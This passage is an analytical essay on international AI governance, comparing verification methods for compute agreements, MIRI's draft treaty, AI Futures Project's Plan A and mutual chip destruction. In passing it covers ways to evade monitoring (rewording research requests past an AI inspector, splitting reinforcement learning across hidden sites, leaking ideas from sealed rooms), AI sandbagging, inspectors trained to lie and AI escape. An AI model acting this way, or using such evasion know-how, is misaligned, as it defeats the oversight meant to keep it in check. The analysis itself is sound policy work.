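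Mazarr proposes a less aggressive version that he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and might cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse and defend its AI infrastructure. Unlike Wildeford and Delaney's version, this one depends on reassurance, so hiding too much would undermine it. Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy likewise relies on resilience to deter conflict without disrupting American progress.

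One objection is that the protection would take years to build, which would give a frightened rival time to attack first. The promises of restraint that Mazarr proposes might reduce the danger, but he admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. A threat of massive retaliation is also hard to believe if the attack has killed nobody. A threat to respond in kind, by sabotaging the attacker's data centres, would be easier to believe but would deter less.

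Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no state suddenly gains an absolute advantage. If he is right, a rival has little reason to risk war over any single step, and resilience looks like a much better policy than threatening sabotage. He accepts that this could change if there were a single profound threshold. In an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead could grow large enough to frighten the other side, and a well-protected project would be the hardest to stop.

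Hardening does the least to address loss of control. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and on detecting dangerous systems, but a foreign government would still have to rely on the developer to notice a problem and shut the system down. The dispersed sites and spare copies that protect a project from saboteurs could also make it harder for the developer to stop a system that had escaped.

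## What an agreement could check

Spies and satellites can show a government where a rival's large data centres are, but they reveal little about what the chips inside are doing. Under an agreement, each side could let the other find out what its chips are doing. Verification means checking, with the parties' consent, that they are keeping to the terms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things worth checking, from the properties of a training run to the uses of a finished model.

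A government would first declare its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would then confirm that the declaration is complete, and after that check what the declared chips are doing. Completeness matters because even accurate records of the declared data centres are worth little if the government has left one out. The International Atomic Energy Agency works in much the same way when it checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) goes through the agency's tools one by one as possible models for AI. The comparison is limited because AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied and sent over a network.

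*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six methods for overseeing work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Each is meant to be enough to expose a violation on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The table adds the simplest check, counting the chips on site.

| Method | Who checks what | Secret at risk | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site count | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Layout of the site | Could start at once | Misses undeclared sites, and says nothing about use |
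| Security features in chips | Chips log the software they run | Code and data, if the chip has a flaw | Some versions are common, but not ones that rivals could trust | Untrusted chip suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted record data passing between chips | Code and customers' data | Needs research and manufacturing | Disguised traffic |
| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors measure total activity, for comparison with declared work | Code, when inspectors re-run samples | Needs research and manufacturing | The owner can overstate what the declared work requires |
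| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Whatever staff know | Nearly ready | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Whatever staff know | Nearly ready | People who lie well |
| National intelligence | Each state's own agencies | Anything they can obtain | In use | Hard for third parties to confirm |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) make deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small data centres at little cost, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty might have to cover secret military uses of AI. They still conclude that rules on data centre computing, which nobody can verify today, could become verifiable with five years of serious effort. They are much less optimistic about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, which move around and which armies won't open to inspection.

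### Finding the chips

New advanced AI chips are easier to control than existing ones because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), explains how AI Futures Project, whose scenario he helped to write, would control new chips. The American and Chinese governments would tell the factories to sell only to licensed customers, and both would send auditors. Investigators could trace existing chips outside the large, visible data centres through the customer records of firms such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

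AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that governments could declare (80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, July 2026). At the optimistic end of the team's range, 0.1% would escape monitoring. These are modelled estimates, and sales records miss smuggled chips. CNAS (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At that median, smuggled chips made up around 6% of the capacity for running AI models that China acquired that year, though the range runs from 1% to 30%. An agreement would probably need an amnesty so that Chinese companies could declare smuggled hardware without punishment.

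Once inspectors have a list of chips, they have to make sure the chips aren't moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways to do this. Inspectors can visit, count the chips and install cameras, which they could start doing immediately if governments let them in. Or a chip can prove its location remotely by using a secret key to answer a coded message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender. The remote method needs fewer visits, but anyone who extracted the key could use it to send answers from the old location while the chip ran somewhere else.

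### Recording what the chips do

The fullest record would come from the chips. Many already have secure boot, which refuses to start software without a valid signature, and some can produce a signed statement of what they ran. But a Chinese inspector has little reason to believe a statement from an American-designed chip, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about a Huawei chip. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that an advanced chip contains no hidden back door.

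Power meters avoid that problem because they sit outside the chip and either side can test them. If 100,000 H100s draw 130 megawatts and the declared work accounts for only 117, inspectors can ask what 10,000 chips were doing. A developer could still cheat by exaggerating how much computing the declared work needs. If it claims to use its chips at 40% of their theoretical speed but has secretly reached 50%, it can finish the declared work on 80% of the chips and use the rest for something else, while the meter shows nothing unusual. Inspectors would therefore need good independent estimates of how efficiently each job can run, and producing those estimates is still a research problem.

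The most detailed design combines several checks. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, proposes the following procedure:

1. Simple devices on the cables between servers copy the traffic and turn each piece into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data.
2. The inspecting state receives only the signed hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data.
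3. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the owner has to bring the matching data into a sealed computing room with no outside connection.
4. Machines in the room check the data against the hashes, run the work again and release only an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand.

Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a very small share of the work. If they sample one piece of work in a million, they have a 95% chance of examining at least one forbidden piece from a cheat who runs three million. Cankaya argues that a state that wants to cheat in secret loses everything if it is caught once. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain, so with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 100, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to remove the incentive.

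Running the work again requires computers to give exactly the same answer twice, which AI servers often don't, because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. The AI company Thinking Machines reports losing about 5% of performance when it fixes this. That is a larger percentage than Kokotajlo's estimate for all the hardware, which would add 0.1 to 1% to the price of a new data centre, or $10 million to $100 million on one that costs $10 billion. He puts the initial equipment for existing sites in the single-digit billions. Cankaya sets engineers a target of less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%. Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, guesses that the regulations as a whole would make chips "a few percent" more expensive. All these figures are small compared with the stakes, so cost seems unlikely to decide whether governments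 agree to verification.

Secrecy might limit what an agreement could check. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, expects new tools to make AI rules credible without states or companies having to expose their secrets. That looks achievable for model weights. If shielding limited hidden leaks from a sealed room to a thousand bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion weights would take about 250 years. But leaking a ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. An AI company's most valuable ideas take up much less data than its models, and a rival that learned them could catch up.

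Even the answers the parties agree to give reveal some information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish between a million possibilities, so an agreement would have to limit how many questions inspectors ask as well as what they may ask.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an AI inspector that reports only a verdict, and such an inspector could also work in the sealed room. Each government would want proof that the other had not trained the inspector to lie on its behalf, and the data centre's owner might plant text designed to mislead the inspector. Harack and colleagues suggest building a data centre, verified by both sides, to run such private checks. They also list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, as an open problem.

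Checking compliance through people may be easier than using any of this equipment, because anyone working on a secret project might report it. If 200 people worked on one and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If careful recruitment cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%. Whistleblower schemes therefore work best against large projects whose staff include people with doubts, and may do little against a small military unit in a country that imprisons informers.

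### Automated research looks like ordinary use

Most of these tools were designed with training in mind, and training leaves distinctive traces. Servers that train a model together have to exchange updates to all its weights. If the model has a trillion weights at one byte each, each update is a terabyte. Serving customers mostly requires passing text in and out, so inspectors could limit each rack of servers to ten megabytes a second without much effect on a chatbot. At that speed, one training update would take more than a day.

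Developers can get around part of this limit. Covenant-72B was trained by computers in different places, which compressed their updates 146-fold and sent them only once every 30 steps. At the same rates, a rack training a trillion-weight model might take about 46 minutes to send data for every five minutes of computing. The speed limit would then slow training about tenfold, although nobody has shown that the technique works for models as large as today's leading ones. Inspectors could also use the size of the input to detect training. An approved model can reproduce a million-token answer from about two megabytes of text, while a training run might use a trillion tokens, a million times as many.

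AI systems doing research would pass both tests. Running a finished model (inference) looks the same on a power meter whether the model is designing its successor or fixing a shop's website. Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect, and argues that totals such as the share of chips used for training would not expose it. The proposed solution is to record the inputs and outputs of every piece of work, so that a sample can be read inside the sealed room.

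Inspectors who read the sample may not be able to tell which requests are AI research. A request to make a piece of code run faster could come from a games studio or an AI company, and a developer could break its research into hundreds of innocent-looking tasks. But an intelligence recursion would involve an enormous number of requests, so inspectors would not have to judge each one correctly. Suppose an AI inspector recognises 95% of research requests and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. In a data centre where 1% of requests are AI research, it would flag about 2% of all requests, and half of those flags would be mistakes. If 30% were research, it would flag about 29%. The share of requests flagged could therefore reveal large-scale research, even if the flags were useless as evidence against any one customer.

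This inspection works until the developer learns what the inspector looks for. A company with thousands of AI researchers could have some of them rewrite requests until the requests passed, and the 95% figure might fall substantially. I know of no published test of such an inspector against a determined state, so a government would have little basis for trusting that figure.

Experiments may be easier to control. Automated researchers can think in a customer data centre, but they need to train models to test their ideas. Kokotajlo suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and development. Plan A would also make companies publish what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stayed private. Any AI research in a private data centre would then be a violation, which would at least give inspectors a clear rule.

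A company could get around this split with reinforcement learning, where most of the computing is inference used to generate the model's many attempts at a task. The company could run these attempts in a monitored customer data centre, send the results to a much smaller hidden one that did the learning, and then load the improved weights back into the first. Inspectors could stop this by allowing only approved weights and re-running samples to confirm that the answers came from those weights.

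How much a cap on experiments would slow progress depends on whether extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, and the data on AI companies' spending were not enough to tell. If extra researchers can't, the cap would hold back even a million AI researchers, but if they can, an agreement that verified experiments and not the thinking behind them might leave much of the acceleration in place.

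### Algorithms that need no large site

Rules on algorithms are harder still to verify. A state can check which methods a large data centre uses, such as whether its models reason in words that people can read, but not what a few researchers discover on a small set of machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* deliberately excludes small-scale work from its verification methods to limit intrusion. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers training through chip tracking but relies on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. Governments can enforce these prohibitions against companies at home, but proving to a rival that they are doing so is much harder and depends mainly on what staff disclose.

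This weakness grows with time. Suppose a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips today, and inspectors can reliably find any group of 1,000 or more. Software has to become 100 times as efficient before the project can fall below that limit, which takes between six and seven doublings. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the growth example, inspectors can reliably find the project for two and a half years. If the agreement slows the doublings to one a year, they can do so for more than six years. Alexander accepts that once a laboratory's worth of ordinary hardware can train a dangerous system, no agreement between states that distrust each other can work, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

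In a discussion of the scenario between AI Futures Project and its readers, one reader wanted to restrict the publication of AI research and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that if those laboratories discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it and could each use it in secret. Plan A instead calls for publishing the research and trying to get most progress from larger training runs, which inspectors can see. Its supporters think small laboratories are unlikely to find a shortcut, and one participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, chip inspections would also restrain most algorithmic progress, though the remaining 10% could still include a very efficient route to superintelligence.

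### A secret project on hidden chips

AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China joins the agreement but hides some chips at a site beneath a hydroelectric dam. The site has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. At CNAS's median estimate of the smuggling rate, bringing in that many chips would take three and a half years, so the number is high but not absurd. If the chips were actual H100s, the site would draw about 650 megawatts, which explains why the scenario places it at a dam.

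Alexander reports the team's calculation that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage, because it would have only 1/200 of the compute that open research has. If the pace of research is proportional to compute, the hidden project would take 200 years to do what open research does in one. If the pace rises with the square root of compute, it would take 14 years, and if the dependence is weaker still (an exponent of 0.3), about five.

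The comparison also depends on who would have done that year of work. A single leading company might have had a fifth of the world's research chips, so the hidden project would be 40 times smaller than the company, rather than 200 times smaller than the whole world's effort. Taking the square root, the company's year of work would take the hidden project about six years. The hidden project could also read everything that the open ones publish. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about its modelling and differing intuitions among its team. A decade is possible, but a government planning its security would be unwise to count on more than about five years.

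The other side would keep looking during those years. A secret project that passed the first inspection would still have to avoid detection every year afterwards, while replacing failed chips, losing staff who know about it and explaining its power stations.

### Prototypes and false alarms

Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare, which looks optimistic given progress in 2026. According to the documentation for *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, the hardware firm Amodo Design graded the 17 engineering tasks its approach to Plan A requires. It rated four as active and most of the others as not started or not on track. *Fides* shows that programmers can build and test the hashing software, but software can't show that a physical tap would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

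Amodo has also tried wiping the memory of a rack of servers, so that inspectors could be sure nobody had left a half-trained model there. Its first test took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes unwiped, enough room for dozens of large models. Keeping long-term storage outside the racks might cut the time to under an hour. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical way to show that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation itself, would remove the need for a sealed room, but they can take a million times as much computing as the original work. Random sampling would reduce the total computing needed, because the owner would have to prove only a tiny fraction of its outputs.

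For work spread over several sites, one suggestion in the discussion of Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* is to treat each cluster as an island and make its owner account for everything that goes in or out. Inspectors would listen to randomly chosen fibre-optic links without the owner knowing which ones.

Even with better equipment, someone will have to interpret the results. Cankaya expects millions of checks a day. If an honest data centre ran five million daily checks and one in a million produced a fault, inspectors would face five false alarms every day. A mismatch might come from cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Governments that excuse every mismatch as a fault can miss real cheating, but treating each one as a violation will soon make the agreement collapse. Critics of Plan A add that the monitoring often works in the plan's own examples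 of failure, but officials defer to the companies they regulate or persuade themselves that a warning is harmless.

Governments can settle part of this in advance. Cankaya wants them to test the system until they know its usual faults, and to agree on steps in which an owner reveals progressively more until both sides can tell an error from a deception. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to a rule from nuclear inspections that would help at the last step. Under that rule, a state that refuses to cooperate has broken the agreement, whatever it was hiding.

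## Agreements to pace or halt automated AI research

Governments have to agree on what to limit before inspectors can check anything. Since late 2025, three proposals have offered possible limits. MIRI's draft treaty would halt most work on more capable AI, AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow it down, and Chan and colleagues list milder measures for governments to consider.

The best-known attempt at joint control of a dangerous technology is the Baruch Plan of 1946. Bernard Baruch, the United Nations representative of the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity and inspect every country. Under the plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs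 destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Talks had stalled by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. A present-day campaign for an AI agreement has taken the plan's name, according to a reader of AI Futures Project's blog.

An AI agreement would face the same two disputes, over when the leading state gives up its lead and who can punish a great power.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Chan and colleagues |
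|---|---|---|---|
| What is limited | Size of training runs, and research towards superintelligence | What AI systems can do, with a ceiling that rises in steps | How fast companies scale up automated research |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, then all states with large AI programmes | Each government at home, with international agreements where possible |
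| Who decides | The two founders, each with a veto | Governments, by bargaining | Mostly national regulators |
| Penalty for cheating | Sanctions, then action to disable the project | Destruction of both sides' newest chips | Left open |
| How it ends | When superintelligence looks safe, perhaps after decades | With superintelligence, around 2040 | No end date |

### MIRI's draft: a halt on larger training runs

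The rules in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* depend on how much computing a training run uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation on a chip.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
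| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is low. DeepSeek used about three times the limit in computing to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Companies could keep running those models. No government could withdraw the many models whose weights anyone can download. The rule on further training would still keep developers from improving them much. Uses such as self-driving cars and medicine could be exempt.

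Within 120 days, owners would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A group of that size needs about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, which makes it a poor tool for secretly training a banned model.

The draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Its authors dislike restricting research but consider it unavoidable, because the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in just over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 achieves now, and anyone with sixteen unmonitored chips could complete a run of that size in a week. Progress can also come in jumps.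 The transformer alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of progress. The authors think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to keep track of them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The draft calls for a halt before AI systems can do much AI research, because automated research would undermine the plan. A finished model running on permitted chips could look for the better algorithms that people are forbidden to seek. Governments would then have to control how companies use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive inspections. The draft dates from November 2025, and companies have automated much more of their research since then, so a government adopting it today would probably need those inspections from the start.

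The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical staff who run the system. If they disagree about relaxing a limit, it stays in place, which favours the halt, but disagreement can also prevent tighter limits. The head of the technical staff could lower a threshold in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments accepted it. If algorithms kept improving despite the ban, either government could keep the limit at 10^24 FLOP while models of that size became steadily more dangerous.

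The halt would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Evidence for that might include a safety research field with years of success and a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. The authors think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

They acknowledge that people would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments might abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, while regulators of nuclear power and other technologies act on risks hundreds of times less likely. The 10% figure comes from surveys and personal estimates, though, and someone who thought the true figure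 was 0.1% would find the drawbacks much harder to justify.

### Plan A: slower progress, in public

In AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not agreed on Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down enough for the world to be ready. The scenario has five main stages:

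1. Countries declare their chips and pause all new training runs, while finished models go on serving customers.
2. After long negotiations, training resumes on condition that companies publish their research.
3. The United States and China set a ceiling on what AI systems can do and raise it together, at the same rate in both countries.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems that match or beat the best human experts, and use vast numbers of them for safety research.
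5. Around 2040, once they trust the systems, governments give them the final say over a few decisions that could end in disaster, such as launching nuclear weapons. The AI systems then develop superintelligence.

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, is the source for the first pause, and Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* is the main source for the later stages. The fourth stage can continue indefinitely if safety research is going badly.

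On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo explained the case for publishing research. If government auditors visited once a month, a company could do something dangerous as soon as they left, or persuade them that it was harmless. If the company published its research logs online as the work happened, its competitors would read them too, and they would have the expertise and a motive to raise the alarm.

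From about 2030, Plan A holds back algorithmic progress and relies on additional chips for most AI progress. Companies can still study new algorithms, but they have to publish them, and governments decide which are too dangerous to use. One reason for this approach is that a hidden project could get hold of a leaked algorithm far more easily than a large data centre. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought adds that plentiful chips let developers use very large models that reason in readable words, while having fewer chips would give them more reason to use smaller models whose reasoning people can't read.

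Plan A's slow path would still seem extremely fast to people living through it. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37. These figures are the team's projections, based on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

Alexander argues against taking much longer than a decade or two, partly because agreements between rivals don't last. The START and New START limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If he is right, this is a serious problem for MIRI's halt, which might have to last much longer.

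Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. According to Lawfare, he has since changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt it. His team has also run about 100 war games, in which the American and Chinese players quite often agreed to a global shutdown, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had already escaped.

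### Mutually assured compute destruction

By the 2030s, Plan A would leave the world with far more chips than it has now. If the agreement then collapsed, a race to superintelligence could be much faster than one in 2029. Kokotajlo suggests that a project one year from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each side could therefore destroy the chips that the other had added since signing. It would work roughly like this:

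1. Each country keeps a stock of chips equal to what it had before the agreement, out of its rival's reach.
2. New American chips stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips need a code from the United States.
3. The United States builds its new data centres somewhere China can easily reach, such as Mongolia, and China builds its own somewhere like Canada.
4. A government that sees its rival starting an intelligence explosion, or can no longer see what its rival is doing, begins with protests and ordinary penalties such as tariffs.
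5. If those fail, it stops sending the codes or moves to seize the data centres. The owners would probably destroy their chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
6. The other government responds in the same way, and both countries are left with their old stocks.

Kokotajlo wants this destruction to be nearly bloodless. A Chinese missile strike on data centres in Virginia, close to Washington, could easily start a world war, but seizing buildings in Mongolia might not. He also wants it to be very expensive for whoever starts it, so that nobody uses it in a trade dispute. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the data centres, he expects other countries to volunteer in return for money or some influence over AI.

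### Lighter measures

Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making companies meet conditions before they scale up automated research. These could include close monitoring of the AI systems doing the work, or a limit on how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Governments could also work with data centre operators on ways to pause particular research jobs without shutting down the whole site. Some automated research might have to run on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder for AI systems to escape. Chan and colleagues do not set a ceiling on AI or a date for superintelligence.

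A limit that held software progress to its present pace would stretch the nine doublings in Chan and colleagues' growth example from 17 months to more than 40. The regulator would need a reliable way to measure software quality, however, and would have to inspect the company's internal work. Otherwise the company could build up unreleased improvements while appearing to comply.

Besides clearer policies on deterrence, Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share incident reports, run war games to practise for an intelligence explosion and negotiate agreements against destabilising AI. Most of these measures would be useful even without a treaty, and a government could start on several immediately, but none would stop a country that was determined to race.

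### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson, who is also one of Chan's co-authors, argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A could make the disaster it is meant to prevent much worse. Chips would pile up while governments hold back software. In the scenario, the world's stock of chips grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

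Banned algorithms would also accumulate, and because companies had published them, a cheater could start using them immediately. More companies and countries would own enough chips to try this. A government that feared a rival might cheat would be tempted to cheat first.

The result depends heavily on how much chips speed up research. If the pace of research is proportional to the number of chips raised to the power α, Davidson's figure implies that α is about 0.7. This exponent also determines how dangerous a hidden project would be. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a* says such a project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that leading companies had before the agreement.

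| α | A one-year explosion, if started in 2033 | The same, if started in 2040 | Time for a hidden project to do a leading company's year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 months | 23 days | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 5 weeks | 4 days | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2 weeks | 14 hours | 11 years |

No value of α makes Plan A safe from both hidden projects and a collapse of the agreement. If chips matter a great deal, hidden projects are slow, but a collapse is extremely dangerous. If chips matter less, a collapse is less dangerous, but a government with a secret site might reach superintelligence within a few years. Kokotajlo says that an explosion limited by chips is easier to govern, but the same dependence on chips makes the growing stockpile dangerous.

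Davidson admits that his objection matters less to someone who is very pessimistic, because making an intelligence explosion faster changes little if it would cause extinction 99% of the time anyway. The objection matters much more to someone who expects scarce chips to prevent an explosion and puts the risk of extinction at 10%, because Plan A might then cause an explosion that would not otherwise have happened.

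His alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. This would make hidden projects more dangerous, since software leaks, and it would probably mean using models whose reasoning is harder to read. But governments could add chips later if software proved too risky, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy thousands of data centres they had already built. That is a good reason to limit chips first, at least until someone shows that the destruction mechanism works. One participant in AI Futures Project's online discussion estimated that heavy restrictions on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

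### Whether anyone would carry out the destruction

If an intelligence explosion took two weeks, the other side would have to detect it and act within days to stop it. A country planning to cheat could prepare by disabling the shutdown codes, copying its best models to another site and readying troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres. A third power would make enforcement even harder. If some of Europe's data centres were within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China, the United States could stop a European project only with China's help.

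Davidson worries most that leaders would decide not to act. A government might not punish the other side for cheating because destroying its rival's chips would mean losing its own, just as a nuclear power holds back from attacking because its enemy would retaliate.

Davidson gives an example in which the United States breaks the agreement in 2040, when China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. If both lose their new chips, the United States again has ten times as much compute as China. China would therefore be worse placed to win the race that followed. Davidson adds that both sides would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and much of their robot workforce, or the country that broke the agreement could quickly rebuild. By then, these factories and robots could make up most of the physical economy.

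Suppose that, on the scale used in the earlier rule for when a state should attack, the danger from the rival's project is 40, and destroying its chips has a 90% chance of removing that danger. The attack is then worthwhile only if the harm from losing one's own chips is less than 36 (90% of 40). That harm might be below 36 in 2031, but it could be far higher by 2040, with most people living on income from AI. The danger would have grown too, but a leader would see the economic loss immediately and might still doubt the experts who warned of the danger.

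Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying the chips would be enormous. He wants it to be, so that leaders would tolerate AI research that worried them a little and destroy the chips only to stop something worse than losing them. But when his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether leaders might refuse to wreck their own economies and so allow a very fast intelligence explosion, he agreed that this worried him.

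Davidson tentatively suggests letting highly reliable AI systems attack as soon as they detect a violation, without human approval. This would make the threat much more credible, but one monitoring error could ruin two economies. Cankaya's design for a monitoring system would produce several false alarms a day at a single site. Few leaders would agree to such an arrangement, and they would probably be right to refuse.

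### Who settles a dispute

Most disputes would never escalate to destroying chips, and Plan A includes little about how to settle them. In one example from its scenario, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators think this is dangerous, but Chinese regulators disagree. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also applies to American companies.

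A critic who debated the plan online with AI Futures Project objects that this is what governments do without an agreement. Treaties normally give the parties a procedure for settling disputes, such as the World Trade Organization's, so that the stronger side can't simply get its way. Under the plan, each government would give its greatest rival the power to wreck its economy, so it would want to know how the two would settle disputes before either used that power.

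Kokotajlo replied that his team had debated how much structure to include, and invited the critic to suggest a better procedure. He also argued that open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each case. That may well be true once the agreement exists, but the critic was partly arguing that governments would hesitate to sign it.

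The critic also thinks a government might use the destruction mechanism for reasons unrelated to an intelligence explosion. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by destroying both countries' chips. Chinese leaders might in turn worry about an unstable American president. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the only warning of an intelligence explosion might come from a panel of experts who disagreed.

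MIRI's draft has an inspection procedure, with a weakness that Baruch tried to avoid. The Executive Council must approve inspections of suspicious sites by consensus, so China could apparently block an inspection in China, and the United States could block one in America. The other government would still have its spies, and a refusal would suggest guilt. But the draft provides no neutral judge that could rule against either government, and neither seems likely to accept one.

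### What people would give up

People would give up the most under MIRI's halt, which would leave them with roughly the AI they already have, apart from approved exceptions. Kokotajlo expects that even today's models, without further improvement, would change the world about as much as the internet did over 20 years, so the loss might feel less severe than it sounds. Still, a halt lasting decades would delay any medical discoveries that need better AI. Plan A would delay superintelligence but let people use expert-level systems for years beforehand.

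According to the critic, Plan A would also reduce privacy, because its rules would allow inspectors physical access to nearly all AI use in a world where most work and politics depend on AI. The plan includes services that keep no record of a customer's conversations, but limits them to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. Services with partial privacy protection could use the equivalent of another 100 million, and services with none could use up to 100 billion. If companies used the full allowance, fully private services would have about a millionth of the world's AI capacity.

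Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would probably be worse under most other plans. Another participant asked why the United States and China would keep the privacy rules once they had the power to ignore them. The destruction mechanism would not punish a government for spying on its own citizens.

Any power to halt AI research can also be used to favour particular companies. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could slow every company except one. A ban on unapproved training would give officials similar power. Researchers at MIRI reply that, without an agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence with very little public oversight. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared international control as safeguards. Their comparison supports an agreement only if superintelligence is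 likely to arrive soon, since otherwise the new powers would be the more immediate danger.

### Whether both governments would sign

The United States would lose much of its lead under both designs. Under Plan A, American companies would have to publish their algorithms, and China's compute would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. Davidson thinks that if the agreement then collapsed, China might win the race with the help of its much larger industry, and that a single dictator might end up ruling the world. Even so, he believes Plan A would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the danger of a global dictatorship.

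Alexander thinks China might sign because the United States would be giving up its lead, and an enforced tie is better for China than losing. The critic doubts that Chinese leaders think they are losing. China is some months behind in AI models, but it leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. Kokotajlo concedes that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side and don't yet take loss of control very seriously. He thinks the United States may be even less likely to want an agreement, since it is ahead.

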